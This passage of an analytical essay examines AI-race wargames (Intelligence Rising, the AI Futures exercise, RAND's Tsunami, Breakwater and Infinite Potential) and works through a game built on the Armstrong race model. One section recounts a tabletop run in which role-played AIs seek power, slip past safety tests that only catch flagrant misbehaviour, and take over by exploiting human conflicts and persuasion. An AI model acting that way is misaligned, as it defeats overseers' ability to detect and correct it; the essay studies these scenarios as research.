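The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and led the process of collecting the others' views. The facilitators had filled in a documentation form for 17 of the games, and Saeri gave each of them a summary of the forms for their own games. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. They then grouped and discussed the answers together.

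The facilitators found that technology companies almost always raced one another when all research was public. In most games governments also raced indirectly by backing their own companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Companies spent much time telling governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until RTAI was close. They then rushed to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to pay for the work. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. In a few, the game ended with a side using nuclear weapons.

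Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and in those few at least one team usually cheated. Negotiations that began near the end rarely satisfied both governments. The facilitators saw the best prospects when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several rounds and agreed on strict verification. Almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, but this did not guarantee a good ending.

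Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Often one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and a theft in the last round could then reverse their positions in the race. Allies sometimes pooled their cyber defences and still lost the dice roll. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced chips. Losing access to its factories slowed AI development but did not stop it.

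The study reports that no team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games. The facilitators also report that pausing at an earlier stage often led to better outcomes. Both can be true because a team may agree to pause while RTAI is still distant but refuse to wait once it can win by deploying.

However, in the online game described above, China spent years validating its system before full deployment. If that game was among the 43, it looks like an exception. The facilitators may not have counted it because China by then had no serious rival, or because they took the checks to be ordinary preparation. A written record of each deployment decision would settle the question, but the facilitators completed forms for only 40 percent of the games and wrote client reports after about a quarter. For many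 of the others, "most games" and "quite a few games" are based on the facilitators' memories, some up to four years old.

### How the design shaped the findings

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own influence on the results, writing that the facilitators pushed narratives in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly, because they had also designed the game. The three facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and regularly exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers. Saeri's procedure stopped one facilitator from answering for the others but could not remove assumptions they already shared.

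The designers also built some of the findings into the rules. They made companies outrun governments unless governments acted early, then found that governments usually reacted too late. They made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to persuade players that progress might be quick. They say the fast schedule later proved surprisingly accurate, but the evidence for that comes from events outside the game. The danger of several teams deploying RTAI comes partly from the rule that each team makes a separate safety roll. If three teams each have an 80 percent chance of success, all three will succeed only 51 percent of the time.

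Other findings depend more on the players. The Chinese government and company teams often spent most of the game around the same table, although no rule or instruction required it and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. This shows how the players imagined China, which may differ from how Chinese officials and executives behave. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, and 8 were played entirely online. The facilitators found that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable portraying Western actors. This weakens the finding that China tended to act more consistently and responsibly than the United States.

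Most groups also knew the subject. In at least 25 games, more than half of the participants either worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Another 14 included at least a couple of such participants. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this knowledge made the play more realistic, and it probably helped players invent plausible moves. But people who have read that AI companies will race may race in the game because they think the role calls for it.

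There is some evidence that role-play can predict behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people forecast decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when asked to imagine themselves in another person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted were much more accurate. This supports having people play a race instead of asking one expert to imagine it. But Green and his colleagues could check their groups' predictions against real decisions. No such check is possible yet for RTAI, because nobody has decided whether to deploy it. Players in a four-hour workshop also risk only losing a game, so they may take gambles that real decision-makers would not.

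The game's three facilitators also report that what they saw made them significantly more concerned about a race, particularly one that leads to war. They watched real people make alarming choices, but they also decided what those choices led to, so their greater concern is partly a response to their own judgements. Neither the rules nor the facilitators' recollections can support the stronger claim in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a news article about the project, that the simulations validate growing alarm about runaway competition.

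The first aim CSER lists for the game is to make RTAI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students; validation was not the main purpose. The facilitators believe the game achieves this aim and describe large changes in players' beliefs, but this is their impression from conversations during and just after games. In 2025 they said that separate research using surveys and interviews was under way. Like the surveys of World Climate, this research could not show whether players' new beliefs were more accurate.

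### Software for the facilitator

The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game in 2022. Its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) describes new standard materials meant to improve consistency, and mentions at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training. Standard materials matter more as the number of facilitators grows, because new facilitators did not help design the game and may rule differently from those who did.

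The workshops now run on a web application built by Modeling Cooperation, a group of software engineers and researchers. The group says about 1,000 people have taken part over five years. A human facilitator still runs each workshop, but the group says that in the past two years its software has automated parts of facilitation and made new facilitators easier to train. In a 2026 funding appeal, it listed planned improvements that included creating teams during a game, adding new kinds of dice roll and improving how policies affect the state of the game.

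Automating the facilitator's work is different from adding a formal race model. If the software subtracted one point from global stability whenever the teams failed to deal with a harmful use of AI, every group would face the same penalty, which would make games easier to compare. But the designers would still have chosen the number, and nobody could derive from it how rational teams should behave. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rules of Intelligence Rising therefore yield no prediction that human teams' behaviour could contradict.

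Modeling Cooperation also works on formal models. It produced *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and maintains a web application for the safety-performance trade-off model, which it developed with the political scientist Robert Trager. Its funding appeal lists the application and the workshop software as different tools and does not propose combining them.

The workshop software could still fix one of the 2025 study's weaknesses. If it stored every move, roll and ruling, researchers could count how often teams broke a treaty and check whether some facilitators' games ended in disaster more often than others'.

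## The AI Futures, Tsunami and Breakwater games: how much is computed

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising use dice and their own judgement to decide whether advanced AI is safe. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group known for the AI 2027 scenario, has a tabletop exercise in which a player plays the AI. RAND has built two games about advanced AI and international rivalry, Tsunami and Breakwater, and runs a large series of shorter crisis exercises called Infinite Potential.

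Whether any of these games is a hybrid depends on what the teams choose, which parts of the world are represented by numbers, what rule updates those numbers, and who decides whether an accident happens. In their summaries, the organisers do not mention a published race model that computes the results.

### Starting in April 2027

The AI Futures exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has developed and run more than 30 iterations. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

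Play begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than people. China has stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. AI is already speeding up research on both sides. The organisers start here because they see it as the last point in their scenario that is close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, and that no AI company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out in the near future. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves.

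Because the AI Futures exercise starts late, its writers have already decided much of what a core model would calculate in a longer game. A game built on Gan's equations could begin with two stocks of compute and calculate how far apart the countries were a year later. The AI Futures scenario sets the gap between the two sides, the theft and the first increase in research speed before play begins. The players can't find out what would have happened if the American company had spent more on security two years earlier.

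The AI Futures Project says that experience from more than a dozen of these exercises, involving hundreds of people, informed its AI 2027 scenario. This resembles the cycle of model, game and revised model that Davis tried with his Korean game, and it is a reasonable way to develop ideas. But later games start from the scenario, so their endings don't independently confirm it. A better check is the project's offer of $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work and at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind about an important forecast.

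Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. In some, governments fail to react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the runs. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. Cyberattacks happen in every run, as might be expected in a game that opens just after China has stolen an AI model.

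### A game in which China wanted a pause

One player has described a run whose starting position was changed so that the Chinese government was unusually competent and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players represented the leading AI companies, Europe and people working on AI safety, among others. They mostly acted as they expected their real counterparts to. One player controlled the AIs.

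Superintelligence was about nine months away, so China had little time. The United States had more compute and more international influence, and China could offer nothing that a leading and stubborn rival wanted. The player thought China would have been in a difficult position even if it had led on safety and put all its resources into closing the compute gap. Another participant thought China could have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more boldly.

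The AIs sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. The AIs also wanted, to some extent, to follow their written instructions, so the players used OpenAI's published specification for its models as a reference. Principles such as human rights took priority over the system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI's operator gives it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. AIs with different prompts often came into conflict.

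At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. The AIs took advantage of conflicts between the humans and won easily.

The same player had earlier played in a game where the American government was the worried and competent one. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. Without an agreement, the United States could have expected to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back a Chinese counterproposal.

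The bargaining argument is plausible even without a game to support it. A country that expects to win a race gives up more by stopping, so it is in a better position to propose a pause than to be talked into one. The two runs add only a little evidence. Different decisions by the players could have changed either ending, and so could the AIs' goals, which the AI player in the second game drew from a set of possibilities. If half the possible draws were dangerous, for example, two games would get one dangerous draw and one safe draw half the time. The player credits the human victory in the earlier game to the pause, but to know whether the pause was necessary, one would also have to know the AIs' goals in that game.

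### Compute, research speed and the AIs' goals

Compute is the clearest quantity in accounts of the game about a Chinese pause. All the AIs in one company's data centres had essentially the same instructions, so they could count as one faction. They made up about 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 percent of the compute, money and access to powerful people, so the players could concentrate on a handful of factions, although in principle there were thousands or millions.

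A faction's share of the world's compute can rise even if nobody builds a chip. If it holds 20 of the world's 100 units and strikes destroy 60 of the other 80, it now holds half of what is left. The strikes also make new chips more important. If Taiwan produces 4 units a month, a month's production is 4 percent of the world's stock before the strikes and 10 percent after them. Something like this happened in the game, where Taiwan suddenly mattered even more. The players may not have foreseen this when the strikes began, and tracking the numbers helps them notice it.

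Someone can do this arithmetic on paper, without a theory of AI. Research speed is harder to work out, because someone has to decide how much AIs speed up research and how much extra compute adds. The AI Futures Project has done forecasting research on takeoff, the speed of progress once AI contributes heavily to its own development. A forecasting model from that work could set the pace of the exercise, or a facilitator could decide each turn how far the two sides had progressed. It is unclear from the organisers' description and the player's account which of these happens. The same people developed the forecasting model and the exercise, but that doesn't establish that the forecasting model is the exercise's core model.

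The AIs' goals come partly from chance. In the game about a Chinese pause, the AI player drew them from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. A person then decided how an AI with those goals would behave. The player's account does not specify the odds in the draw or whether the companies' safety work could change them. If it could not, the companies could look for dangerous goals but not make them less likely.

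The odds, like RAND's choice of Soviet programs in the 1980s, would affect any count of endings across runs. If half the possible draws gave a misaligned AI and play had no effect on the draw, 30 games would usually produce between 10 and 20 misaligned AIs.

The outcome also depends on an assumption about how persuasive AIs are, even if nobody writes it down as an equation. In the player's experience, AIs in these exercises can effectively take over the world by persuasion before they are superhuman at it, because everyone important relies on AI advice. People under an AI's influence might also rewrite the AI's specification to suit the AI's values. The player was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. A group that gave its AIs less influence might see a different ending even if every government made the same choices.

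### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change relations between states. RAND defines AGI as AI that matches humans in most or all domains. Players face the decisions of national leaders who are developing AGI and introducing it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. A country could build AGI first and still suffer from adopting it badly. RAND drew lessons about how nations might behave and how to design games on such policy questions.

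This wide scope would make Tsunami hard to compute. None of the race models by Gan, Armstrong and colleagues, or Fudenberg and Koh represents cultural change. To run Tsunami on one of those models, the designers would have to invent more equations or leave a large part of the game to a white cell.

Breakwater has a narrower subject. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces it as a way to study preventive action, meaning attacks on parts of a rival's AI industry to get ahead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. The attacks might use military force, cyber operations or other means outside normal peacetime conduct. RAND wants to know when competitors would resort to them, how beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable.

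Beliefs about the timeline could matter a lot. Suppose a team thinks that its rival will reach AGI in 12 months and that its own country will need 15. A cyberattack that delays the rival by six months would turn a three-month deficit into a three-month lead. If the team's country needs 24 months instead, the same attack would risk a war and still leave the country six months behind.

Researchers could study the effect of such beliefs without a core model by giving groups different intelligence estimates and comparing what they did. But someone still has to decide how long an attack delays the rival. If the game staff rule that the delay is only two weeks, few teams may think an attack worth the risk, whereas a delay of three years could tempt even cautious players. The frequency of attacks would then be evidence of how players behave only under the assumed delay.

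RAND's summaries of Tsunami and Breakwater do not specify whether equations, a fixed schedule or the game staff advance the technology, so they give no grounds for calling either game a hybrid. RAND presents results from early plays of Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses, which is sensible for a new game, especially one about whether countries would start a conflict.

A game like Breakwater could still provide evidence against a formal model's predictions if the teams had the same payoffs and options as the players in the model. For example, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium of a simple race between the United States and China. If the teams regularly showed restraint, their behavior would contradict that prediction.

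Players' willingness to attack should be interpreted more cautiously, because people come to a wargame expecting to act. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) write that games give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. A president can wait months for better intelligence, but a player who waits may have nothing to do for the rest of the session. A finding that teams rarely attacked would therefore be more persuasive than one that they often did.

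### Crises written in advance

In the Infinite Potential exercises, RAND writes a crisis involving advanced AI, and players discuss how a government or another institution should respond. The exercises do not simulate a race. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour exercises, each using one of nine scenarios. They total more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to an average of about 13 players per exercise.

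*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about six sessions, describes one example, the Cyber Surprise scenario. Players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the US president in emergencies. They learn that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair weaknesses in software. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as the weaknesses disappear. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption just before a typhoon. China may be responsible, the AI may have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else may be exploiting the confusion.

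The players choose what to recommend. They do not divide compute between research and safety, and no equation calculates how much stronger LING MAO becomes. RAND wrote the worsening of the crisis into the scenario. It also left open on purpose whether an accident had happened, since that uncertainty was part of the problem the players faced.

Many players worried that the balance of power was shifting for good, and wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. The script strongly encouraged this reaction by showing them an advantage that was vanishing day by day. They could still have decided that the risk of retaliation was too great, so their recommendations are some evidence of how people with this background think under pressure. The sessions provide no evidence that the sabotage would have worked.

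Another scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to an AI race, but RAND also scripts the update for its second turn. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

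In a race game, the teams would then see what their aggressive response achieved. If they seized a data centre or paid for a crash programme, the core model or the white cell would change the number of months remaining. A scripted second turn is the same whatever the teams do. Two players can learn from it that they disagree because they define AGI differently, but they can't learn that a crash programme made the danger arrive sooner.

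A script does make it easier to compare groups than a game in which each run develops differently. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same scenario. If all four groups receive the same information and only three recommend the same response, the difference must come from the players or from how staff ran the discussion. RAND's automated wargames of the 1980s varied the situation while keeping the players' rules fixed. Running one scenario with different players, as these exercises do, takes fewer resources and is better suited to studying people.

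The players' conclusions are easily overstated. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' fears about AI and ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. One of its takeaways is that players "found" such campaigns succeed because the targeted people already distrust government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. But RAND had written the campaign to succeed, and the players offered an explanation for its success without testing any messages on the public. Only research on real audiences could establish whether that explanation is right.

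The word "model" can cause similar confusion. Sytsma (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games that the abstract describes as "modeling AI economic disruption dynamics". The players in these games respond to a written account of the disruption, not to equations for wages and unemployment, and the recommendations are the ones they believed necessary.

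### What an outsider needs to know

The organisers have good reasons to keep their games simple. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page calls the exercises "portable, time-efficient tools", and busy officials are more likely to spare two hours than nine days. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has helped its own staff and many participants think about how AGI might develop. For these purposes, a facilitator who can respond at once to a missile strike on a data centre may be more useful than a set of equations that doesn't cover such an event.

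The lack of published rules is a problem when someone uses a game's ending as evidence about a real race. Suppose someone reports that strikes on data centres in a game gave governments enough time to negotiate a treaty. Before the strikes, the leading company was nine months from superintelligence. The table shows how long the remaining work would take under two possible rules, if nobody replaced the lost chips and nothing else changed.

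| Share of the company's compute destroyed | Research speed proportional to compute | Research speed proportional to the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half | 18 months | 12.7 months |
| Three-quarters | 36 months | 18 months |
| Nine-tenths | 90 months | 28.5 months |

Destroying half the compute gives the negotiators nine extra months under one rule and less than four under the other. If they needed six months to agree, the treaty's success depended on the rule as much as on their diplomacy. Readers can see this and quickly recalculate the result if they know the rule. Otherwise, they may conclude that bombing data centres is a promising way to get a treaty.

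The same difficulty applies to accidents. If a game ends with a safe superintelligence, an outsider needs to know the odds of an accident to tell whether the teams' safety work helped or they were lucky. As in Intelligence Rising, the odds might also differ from run to run. A facilitator might make disaster more likely after a careless game, or less likely because an early disaster would leave a dozen people idle for three hours. Either decision could be good for the session, but unless someone recorded the decision, a count of the endings would be misleading.

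Publishing the rules would leave other problems unsolved. League and Dawson point out that wargames usually have few runs, and that the players and adjudicators vary as well as the structure of the game. The player who described the Chinese pause did not reveal who had played which role, because the session followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what happened but not who took part. The rule makes it easier for an employee of an AI company, for example, to play a reckless executive without being publicly identified, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the person playing China knew much about the Chinese government.

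Designers may also want to hide some rules from players during a game. Real leaders don't know how many months they have left or the exact odds that their AI is safe, and a team that knew both could treat the race as a calculation. That reason no longer applies once the game is over, so the organisers could then release the starting compute, the rule for research speed, the odds behind the AIs' goals and a log of the facilitator's rulings, without naming any players. An outsider could replay the recorded decisions with a different rule for research speed and find the first turn at which the teams would have faced a different situation. The recorded decisions would be a poor guide after that turn, because the players might have chosen differently, and the game would have to be run with another group to see what people would do.

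## A race model turned into a game: a worked example

A two-team game built on a simple AI race model needs so few rules that an outsider can recompute its ending by hand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Its model has no compute or turns, so a game designer has to invent rules for both. In this example, changing one invented number changes the winner, even though both teams make the same choices as before.

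### The rules of the race

Each team has capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the higher c − s builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while the loser's precautions make no difference. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

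Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win by choosing a level just below s − d. It would then receive almost s − d, because that is the probability that its AI is safe. If it accepts defeat, it receives (1 − e)s. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

s − d ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s ≤ d/e

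The leader wants the most safety it can have without losing, so its predicted safety is d/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. For example, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

Their paper's formula for the average risk when chance sets the capabilities allows a second check. For two teams with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives about 42 percent. Averaging the risk 1 − d/e over all possible leads, and counting any lead above 0.5 as completely safe, gives the same result.

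The predicted safety level is a prediction about behaviour, so in the game people choose the safety levels. The core model only compares the scores and draws a random number to decide whether a disaster happens. Experiments could compare people's choices with d/e. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) already reports that participants who lagged in a simplified race leaned more towards the unsafe option.

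The prediction depends on how the teams commit to their choices. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might cut its safety a little in response to the other's cuts. In the example, a leader at full safety would lose to a follower with safety just below 0.9, so the leader would cut its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the follower would cut again. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.2, at which point the follower expects 0.1 whether it undercuts the leader or accepts defeat.

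A binding promise would prevent this. If the leader publicly committed to a safety level of 1 before the follower chose, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader would receive about 0.45 from the follower's probable success, instead of 0.2 from a risky victory, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to about 10 percent. If the follower instead committed first, say to 0.95, the leader could choose complete safety and still win. A designer who lets one team make an enforceable promise therefore removes most of the danger before play starts.

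If both teams choose in secret and reveal their choices at the same moment, the race is still dangerous but the prediction is less exact. If ties go to the leader, any leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2 can be part of an equilibrium. For example, a leader who expects a completely reckless rival can't go above 0.1 without losing. The formula d/e gives the safest of these equilibria, which is where gradual cuts from full safety would stop. If a human leader chose 0.15, that would contradict the formula, but both teams could still be responding sensibly to each other.

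### Four turns of play

The invented compute rules determine each team's capability, which the original model draws at random. Team 1 starts with 10 units of compute and Team 2 with 8, and both start with no capability. In each of four turns, a team divides its compute between research and building more compute. Each unit used for research adds 0.02 to the team's capability. Each unit used for building adds r new units, which the team can use from the next turn on. Compute never wears out. After the fourth turn, the teams choose their safety levels, and the rest of the game follows the Armstrong model.

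Team 1 always uses half its compute for research and half for building, while Team 2 uses all of its compute for research. The table shows both teams' results for two values of r. Team 2's results are the same in both cases because it never builds.

| Turn | Team 1's compute, r = 0.5 | Team 1's capability, r = 0.5 | Team 1's compute, r = 0.8 | Team 1's capability, r = 0.8 | Team 2's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
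| 1 | 10.0 | 0.100 | 10.0 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.240 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 0.381 | 19.6 | 0.436 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 0.577 | 27.4 | 0.710 | 0.640 |

When r is 0.5, Team 2 finishes ahead by 0.640 to 0.577. With an enmity of 0.5, the formula predicts that the team will choose a safety level of about 0.13, so the predicted risk of disaster is about 87 percent. When r is 0.8, Team 1 finishes ahead by 0.710 to 0.640, and the predicted risk is about 86 percent.

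Players would probably draw opposite lessons from these two runs, since going all out for research beats patient investment in one and loses to it in the other. Both lessons come from r, which the designer made up.

The predicted risk hardly changes because the two leads are almost the same size. Between the two cases, at an r of about 0.65, the teams would tie, so the predicted safety would be 0 and disaster would be certain. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps both teams' plans for dividing their compute the same.

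| Assumption | Team ahead | Lead | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, r = 0.5 | Team 2 | 0.063 | 87% |
| r = 0.8 | Team 1 | 0.070 | 86% |
| Three turns instead of four | Team 2 | 0.099 | 80% |
| Five turns instead of four | Team 1 | 0.021 | 96% |
| Each unit of research adds 0.1 | Team 2 | 0.317 | 37% |
| Enmity of 0.1 | Team 2 | 0.063 | 37% |
| Enmity of 1 | Team 2 | 0.063 | 94% |

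The figure of 87 percent therefore comes mostly from the choice of units. If a unit of research adds 0.1 instead of 0.02, every capability is five times as large and so is the lead, but the safety scale still runs from 0 to 1. The leader can then choose a much higher level of safety and still win. To justify a particular figure, a designer would need evidence of how much compute it takes to make up for a given level of precautions, which the Armstrong model does not provide.

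Because enmity is a payoff, players may act on their own level of it instead of the one on their briefing sheet. A team that chooses very little safety may be following the formula with a higher enmity than it was assigned.

Team 1's plan is also poor. If it had spent everything on research, it would have reached 0.800 and won in both cases. Building first and researching later would be better still. When r is 0.8, two turns of building followed by two of research give it a capability of about 1.3. Since Team 1 starts with more compute and has the same options as Team 2, it can always win the capability race by using the best plan. Players would probably discover this after a run or two, and then the only interesting decision would be how much safety to choose.

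Part of the problem is that the teams know when the game ends. Compute that Team 1 builds in the fourth turn never gets used. With r at 0.5, if Team 1 had switched everything to research for that turn, it would have won by 0.772 to 0.640, with a predicted risk of 74 percent. Real developers don't know when the race will end. A designer could reproduce that uncertainty by ending the game at random, but would then have to choose the odds, which would affect how long a team benefits from building more compute.

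### What the teams know

The prediction also depends on what the white cell reports. The formula d/e applies only if both teams know the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version in which each team knows only its own capability and considers every rival capability up to some maximum equally likely. In that version, with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the predicted safety is a team's own capability divided by 1.5.

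In the case where r is 0.5, this rule gives Team 2 a safety level of about 0.43 and Team 1 about 0.38. Team 2 still wins, but the predicted risk falls from 87 to 57 percent. A team that can't see how close its rival is has less reason to cut safety at the last moment.

Secrecy lowers the risk in this game because the race is unusually close. If two teams drew their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average lead would be a third, about five times the lead here. Averaged over all such draws, secrecy raises the risk at this level of enmity from about 42 percent, when teams know both capabilities, to about 56 percent, when they know only their own.

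Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't even know their own capability. With the same numbers, both teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. This version would be hard to play with the invented compute rules, since a team can add up its own research.

### A theft that the equations leave out

Suppose r is 0.5 and the fourth turn has just ended. Before the teams choose their safety levels, Team 1 announces that it has stolen the weights of Team 2's model. The rules do not cover theft, so the white cell has to decide how much the copy is worth.

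It might halve the gap, ruling that Team 1 can learn something from the weights but can't reproduce the skills of the people who made them. Team 1's capability then rises from 0.577 to 0.608, and the predicted risk rises to about 94 percent. Or it might rule that owning a copy is as good as having built the model. That closes the gap, so the predicted safety is 0 and disaster is certain.

The timing of a ruling can matter more than its size. If the white cell closed the gap after the third turn instead of the fourth, both teams would have a capability of 0.480. Team 1 would then add more in the last turn, because it has more compute, and would win by 0.675 to 0.640. The predicted risk would be 93 percent. Making the override one turn earlier would therefore change the winner, and anyone reading only the final scores would think Team 1 had won because of its investment.

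Sabotage, by contrast, lowers the predicted risk. If Team 2 attacked its rival's data centres and the white cell took 0.1 from Team 1's capability, the lead would grow to 0.163 and the predicted risk would fall to 67 percent. Players might object that an attack would also make the teams hate each other more. If the white cell agreed and raised enmity to 1, the predicted risk would be 84 percent, and almost all of the reduction would be lost. The model doesn't specify how much enmity an attack should add.

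### Replacing the core model

Three other formal models could replace the Armstrong model in a two-team game. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a race in which developers trade safety against performance. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) tracks the gap between a leading and a following economy after AGI arrives. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies two countries that decide whether to accelerate. RAND published the last two models.

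| Core model | What the players would decide | How time passes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A level of safety | One decision | Probability 1 − s, once the winner has built its AI |
| Trager and colleagues | A balance of safety and performance | One competition | Less likely as safety rises |
| Sytsma | Nothing, unless designers add policies | Continuously, over 20 years | None |
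| Abraham and colleagues | Baseline or accelerated development | One decision, or rounds until AGI arrives | A fixed cost when AGI arrives, if either side accelerated |

**Safety and performance.** In the Armstrong model, adding a point of safety always sets a developer back one point in the race. In the trade-off model, this ratio can change. A safety breakthrough makes a system of given performance less dangerous, but competing developers may respond by building stronger and riskier systems. Modeling Cooperation's introduction to the web application calls this risk compensation and compares it to the effect of seatbelts. It can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough. The exception is when developers have already reached the highest performance they can practically achieve. They can't turn extra safety into extra performance, so the breakthrough reduces the risk.

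The introduction explains the trade-off in words and graphs, so the formula in this numerical example is invented. Suppose the risk of disaster, in percent, is half a system's performance score, and both teams accept a risk of 20 percent. They build systems that score 40. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. If the teams still accept 20 percent, they build systems that score 80 and nobody is safer. But if no system can score above 50, the risk falls to 12.5 percent.

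In the worked game, this model would require a third use for compute. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* by one of its authors, describes a closely related race in which spending on safety determines the chance of disaster and spending on performance determines competitiveness. With the third use, Team 1 could use its extra compute to be safer than its rival without falling behind, which only a lead in capability allows in the Armstrong model.

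Designers would also have to remove some behaviour from the web application, which compares scenarios after the developers have adjusted to them. If the program showed the final risk as soon as a breakthrough occurred in the game, the players would not get to decide how much extra performance to pursue. The designers would need only the rule linking safety and performance, and could leave the response to the teams.

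A further change is to make a small lead worth less. In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets races vary in how decisive they are, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. If the chance of winning were proportional to capability, Team 2's 0.640 against 0.577 would give it a 53 percent chance instead of a certain win. Team 1 would then have much less reason to abandon its precautions to overtake a rival only slightly ahead.

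**A growing or shrinking lead.** Sytsma's model replaces the two capabilities with gaps between the leader and the follower. It measures gaps in technology (x), deployment of AI (z), hardware (h) and income (y) as differences in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality and a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

Change in x = φ + λₓx + β × min(z, h)

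Change in z = ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

Change in h = ψ + μy + λₕh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are temporary head starts. The three λ terms determine whether a gap shrinks or grows by itself. Better technology speeds up deployment through ρ, and deployment improves technology through β, because developers learn from systems in use. Income pays for hardware through μ. The term τ slows deployment when deployment runs ahead of hardware.

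These equations do not include player decisions, but Sytsma represents two policies as changes to the parameters, and a game could offer these policies to the follower. One, called full-stack denial, restricts a rival's access to advanced compute and its ability to build more. The medium version reduces β and μ by a fifth, raises τ by two-fifths, and lowers λₓ by 0.04 and λₕ by 0.02.

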